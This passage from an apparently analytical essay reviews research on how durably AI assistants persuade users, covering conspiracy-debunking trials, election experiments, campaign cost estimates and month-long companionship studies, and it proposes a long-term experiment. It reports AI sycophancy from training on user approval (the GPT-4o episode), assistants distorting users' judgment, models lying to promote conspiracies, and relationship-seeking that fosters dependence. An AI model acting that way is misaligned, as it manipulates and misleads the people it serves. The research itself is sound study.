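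OpenAI also planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In its first statement about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The change could help when people come to regret what an assistant encouraged, and Sharma and colleagues found signs of such regret. Users gave below-average ratings to conversations after which they appeared to have adopted a value judgment that wasn't their own or acted against their values, but above-average ratings to conversations that only carried the risk of this. But the woman who never learns that her sister was right would not feel this regret. If she is still content a year later and still brings her quarrels to the assistant, a score based on long-term satisfaction would count her case as a success.

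## Do the effects of AI conversation last, and do they appear in everyday use?

Optimists still have a good argument that some of the gap between the results for recommenders and assistants may come from the tests rather than the systems. Most experiments on recommenders used the real feeds of people who were already on Facebook, YouTube or X, and many followed them for weeks or months, whereas most experiments on assistants paid people to have one conversation and asked for their opinions straight afterwards.

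Outside an experiment, people can ignore an assistant, close the window or ask someone else. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) give some idea of how much this might matter in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain when it was shown on YouTube. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

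In the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.8 points at first and 3.2 points a month later. If only 14% of the effect carried over to everyday life, as experts estimated for advertisements, those figures would fall to about 1.2 and 0.4 points, much like the effects of feeds. But advertisements interrupt people who came for something else, while someone who asks an assistant a question has chosen to read the answer. The reduction should therefore be smaller for assistants, though nobody has measured how much smaller.

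### How long one conversation lasts

The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans in the study described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received this description and argued against the theory over three rounds of chat, which took 8.4 minutes on average. A control group talked with the model about something unrelated. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

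In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the second, it fell by 12.3 points more. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and detected no fading of the effect. Even if the 14% who didn't answer had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

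These figures date from before a correction. *Science* issued an expression of concern about the paper because the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public data (Phelan, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*). In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. The description of the corrected data still gives a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The main finding therefore looks sound, although the two-month result comes only from the first experiment, which has 748 people in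 the corrected data.

Other effects faded much faster. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned 5,198 Americans to a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about college tuition for unauthorized immigrants, a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, or an unrelated video. On an index of support for such policies, the conversation's effect was equivalent to about 9 points out of 100, and 57% of it remained after five weeks. The video had almost the same effect and lost almost the same share of it, so the conversation's effect was not notably more durable. This agrees with the one-month follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues.

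The effect on conspiracy beliefs may have lasted so well because few people hear a new argument for their conspiracy theory in the following weeks, whereas people keep hearing about immigration. It may also have lasted because the chatbot answered each person's own evidence, which left them fewer reasons to return to their old view. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

A newer project supports the idea that whether an effect lasts depends on what people hear next. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but a later correction reversed the increase. In everyday life, someone would have to supply that correction,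 and the person would have little reason to look for one. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative and more collaborative than those who heard the case against it.

That project also gives a reason for optimism about ordinary assistants. Telling a model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The large increases in false belief came from models that were allowed to lie.

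One conversation may also affect how people judge subjects it didn't cover. In the first of the 2024 experiments, belief in 15 common conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points on average, although each conversation covered only one theory. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two later experiments with 1,514 people who held conspiratorial beliefs about the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 or the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. According to the article, the results suggest that a conversation could make people less susceptible to conspiracy theories about future events. If so, asking people only about the original subject could miss some of an assistant's lasting influence.

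### Voters before an election

Elections are a harder test of persuasion because many voters are loyal to a party. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election or the 2025 Polish presidential election. *Nature* published the referees' reports and the replies to them in a *Peer Review File*, which gives an unusually full account of the objections.

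In the American experiment, a conversation moved the preferences of 2,306 participants by about 3 points on a scale from full support for Kamala Harris to full support for Donald Trump. After 41 days, 34% of the effect remained, or about one point. This is a little less than the immediate effect of the average presidential advertisement in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues.

The effects in Canada and Poland were at least two to three times as large as in the US presidential race. In Massachusetts, where 501 people discussed a ballot measure to legalize psychedelics, opinions moved by roughly 10 to 23 points, depending on people's initial views. Lin and colleagues suggest that Americans had already heard so much about Trump that more facts made little difference. This fits evidence that campaigns persuade people far more easily on ballot measures than in general elections. Because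 the effect depends so heavily on the subject, a single figure for "the effect of AI conversation" would be misleading.

One referee worried that people willing to spend several minutes talking with a chatbot may be more open than others to new arguments. Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because it makes the groups comparable with each other but not with voters who would never have started the conversation. The same referee worried that distraction and cynicism might weaken the effect in a real campaign. Another referee asked whether people who dropped out differed from those who stayed.

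Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the results carry over to real politics, according to Nature Asia's summary of the paper. Knowing this might have made them more guarded than usual. Users would not be on guard against an assistant that slipped a preference into an answer about something else, so the artificial setting may have understated some effects while overstating others.

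The first referee also complained that the study fitted more than 40 statistical models without correcting for the number of tests, and thought a correction would bring the effects down to the level of earlier human persuasion. A standard correction makes it harder to call a result significant, but doesn't shrink the estimated effect. The complaint therefore counts mainly against the narrower findings, such as differences between policy topics, some of which were barely significant.

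One referee asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale, because a shift from 100 to 98 counts towards the average but changes nobody's vote. The revised paper answered this question. A second objection was that the original experiment measured no behaviour, such as turnout or donations. All the referees eventually accepted the paper, but the follow-up after 41 days still measured what people said about the candidates, and small differences in what people say may not affect what they do.

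### The cost of getting people to talk

A chatbot can persuade only people who talk with it. Chen and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating what it would cost a campaign to win one additional supporter. They assumed that a conversation raises support by 5 percentage points a month later, as in their immigration experiment, and then measured what it cost to get people to talk with the chatbot. Dividing the cost of a conversation by 0.05 gives the cost per person persuaded.

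| How they recruited people | Cost per conversation | Cost per person persuaded |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, a website for paid surveys | $2.39 | $48 |

For comparison, a video advertisement costs an estimated $100 per person persuaded. A view costs about 5 cents, and the estimate assumes that each view raises support by 0.05 percentage points, which is 1% of the effect in the survey.

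The comparison depends on that last assumption. Chen and colleagues used the lowest of the experts' estimates of how much of an advertisement's effect survives, and they didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median estimate of 14%, an advertisement would cost about $7 per person persuaded, far less than any of the chatbots. If only about 2% of its effect survived, it would cost about as much as the cheapest chatbot. If 14% of the chatbot's effect survived too, the chatbot's lowest cost would rise to about $340. So these estimates don't show that chatbots are a cheaper way to campaign, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect. People recruited through Prolific seemed more willing to engage with it than people recruited through Meta.

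Getting many people to talk to the chatbot is also difficult. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, only 73 (less than 1%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. Chen and colleagues calculate that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 votes. Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Hackenburg and Margetts (2025) similarly say in *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* that the large effects they found may shrink in practice because few people want a long, effortful conversation about politics.

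This is a strong argument against expecting much from a campaign's chatbot, at least for now, but it is weaker when applied to an assistant that people already use. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that six leading chatbots had a combined 121 million daily users in March 2025. If one user in a hundred raised a given subject on a given day, that would be 1.2 million conversations, more than the campaign could buy by advertising to half the adults in America. The company that runs the assistant pays nothing extra to start them. Users will also raise subjects such as a job or a divorce, on which their attitudes are often less firm than on a presidential election.

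The low take-up does protect people in one way, because anyone who doesn't want to be persuaded about immigration can avoid a chatbot that advertises a conversation about it. A slant in an assistant they opened to plan a trip is harder to avoid.

Chen and colleagues' second experiment complicates the claim that conversation persuades better than fixed messages. Among 5,267 people, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, and the advertisements did slightly better on one measure. This may be because the chatbot was instructed to listen, build rapport and show compassion, following guidelines from human canvassing, and wrote a median of only 281 words per conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments, a single unrestricted AI reply was longer than that. An ordinary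 assistant's influence may therefore depend on how much it writes, which users partly control by how much they ask.

### What a short experiment can miss

Some researchers think more experiments of this kind would not settle the question, however many people took part. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) object to defining persuasion as a change in attitude between two surveys. They count slower changes too, such as new habits of looking for information. They also argue that the same reply can seem like expertise to one person and corporate messaging to another, depending on what each thinks an AI system is and whose interests it serves.

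Wardle and colleagues read the transcripts of the 2024 conspiracy experiments. Resistance was central to the conversations with people most invested in their theory. Some called the chatbot naive or gullible for trusting official sources, some said that liberals had programmed it, and one wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." Wardle and colleagues worry that arguing with the chatbot may have strengthened these people's beliefs, and that a bad experience might put them off AI systems in general.

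The transcripts can't show this, because they don't record what the same people would have believed without the conversation. The experiment can address it for groups. The original analysis estimated that the conversation reduced belief in every subgroup, including people with little trust in AI. Among those who called their theory extremely important to them, the average reduction was about 6 points, with an interval from 0.3 to 11.4. Some individuals may still have become surer of their theory, but not enough of them to turn the estimated effect into an increase in any subgroup.

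Wardle and colleagues also point out that researchers can't control what the chatbot says, since each conversation develops differently from the same short instruction. That makes it hard to explain why a conversation worked, but it doesn't undermine the estimate of the average effect, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the combination of model, instruction and conversation. The estimate may not apply to another model, or to the same model with a differently worded instruction.

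Their argument matters most for effects that build up. A single conversation gives the user little chance to form a habit of asking the assistant first, or to learn from experience whether to trust it. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but a user who catches an assistant in several errors may instead learn to discount it. Averages from ten-minute conversations with strangers can't show which is more common.

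A field experiment would be more realistic but is difficult to run, because people who have consented to a study of persuasion know that someone is trying to persuade them. In the best-known attempt to avoid this problem, researchers at the University of Zurich had chatbots argue with people on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without permission and against the forum's rules. Wardle and colleagues call that research unethical, and the university's quick response suggests that nobody is likely to repeat it soon.

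### Weeks of daily use

A few trials have followed people for about a month. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations.

In a four-week trial, people who used a chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, and they socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk with chatbots more. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial can't show how four weeks with one compares with four weeks without. It measured wellbeing and dependence, so it doesn't show whether anyone's opinions or tastes changed.

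Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) address the question more directly in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. In trials totalling 3,532 people, they adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly, and randomly assigned people to different settings. Over four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions became less appealing, but signs of attachment grew, as did people's intention to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health.

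This study is some of the best evidence that an assistant's manner can change what people want, because the researchers varied that manner at random and followed people for weeks. But an intention to seek companionship may fade once the study ends, so the result doesn't prove a lasting change in preferences. The researchers also set the model's behaviour directly rather than training it on user approval, although the moderately relationship-seeking versions, which people liked most, also produced the most attachment.

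Sharma and colleagues used an automated classifier to look for three risks in 1.5 million conversations from everyday use of Claude. They found the potential for a severely distorted view of reality in about one conversation in 1,300, for a severely distorted value judgment in about one in 2,100, and for actions that severely conflicted with the user's own values in about one in 6,000. Milder forms appeared in roughly one conversation in 50 to 70.

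Severe cases are rare, but they would still be numerous on a large service, since one in 1,300 of 100 million conversations is about 77,000. This rate is per conversation, so it doesn't show how many people are affected. Someone who has ten conversations a day has many more chances to encounter a severe case than someone who has one a week, and the cases may be concentrated among a few users.

Unlike the experiments' effects, the rates also measure only the risk that a conversation will distort a user's judgment. The classifier usually has no information about what the user did afterwards or would have decided alone. Someone who asks Claude to write a message to her partner and sends it unchanged may have let Claude make a judgment for her, or may have wanted help wording a decision she had already made. The classifier would also miss a slow change that built up over a hundred conversations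 if each looked harmless. Sharma and colleagues therefore show that people sometimes cede judgment to an assistant in everyday use, but not how much their beliefs and preferences change as a result.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment has all the necessary features: real use over months, random assignment, and assistants that differ in how heavily they were trained on user approval. A company could run one with existing methods. Meta has trained versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to users' heart reactions, and Chai Research has measured how many users remained after 30 days.

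The experiment would need at least four groups. Three would use versions of the same assistant for whatever they liked for six months, each version trained with a different weight on user approval (zero, moderate or high). The fourth would agree to go without an assistant. Ideally, participants would rarely have used one before, because the experiment on X suggests that switching a system off can fail to reveal the effects it has already had on long-term users.

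Before the study started and every month afterwards, the researchers would ask participants about politics and about subjects people commonly seek advice on. They would record how certain participants were, whom they consulted before making decisions, and some real choices, such as what they bought with a voucher. They would compare each person with their own starting point, so that changes in opposite directions wouldn't cancel out.

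After six months, all four groups would use the same assistant, with no weight on approval, for another two months. Any remaining difference could not come from what the assistant was telling them at that point. Groff proposed a similar test for recommenders.

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ standard deviations between two groups, each group needs about

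15.7 × (1 − *c*²) / δ²

people, where *c* is the correlation between a person's answers before and after. With *c* at 0.8 and δ at 0.03, about the precision of the Meta experiment on chronological feeds, each group needs about 6,300 people. Chen and colleagues lost a third of their participants in five weeks. With the same loss over the whole experiment, the researchers would have to start with about 9,400 per group, or 38,000 in all. That is a lot of people, but Allcott and colleagues had almost as many Facebook users in their experiment on political advertisements.

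The optimists would have their best evidence yet if all four groups ended up alike, within narrow bounds and on subjects where people had no firm views. People would have talked freely for months with a system trained to please them and changed little. A null result on partisanship alone would be weak evidence, because hardly anything changes partisanship in six months.

The three assistants might instead change people equally, compared with using no assistant. The influence would then come from conversation or information in general, and reducing the weight on approval would not reduce it. Much of that influence could be welcome, for example if people learned more about their own illnesses. The researchers would need to check whether the new beliefs were true before calling the change harmful.

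If a higher weight led to larger changes, the experiment would show that training on approval causes influence and measure the size of the effect. If the differences disappeared in the final two months, when everyone had the same assistant, that would mean people had been responding to the replies they were getting at the time. If they remained, in what people chose as well as what they said, that would be evidence that people's preferences had changed.

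A higher weight could also reduce some kinds of influence. An assistant that agrees with everyone might change users' political opinions less than one that volunteers unwelcome facts. If its users also became more certain they were right in personal disputes and asked fewer friends for a second opinion, the same training would have made them harder to persuade and more dependent on the assistant. An experiment that measured only average attitudes would show only a small effect.
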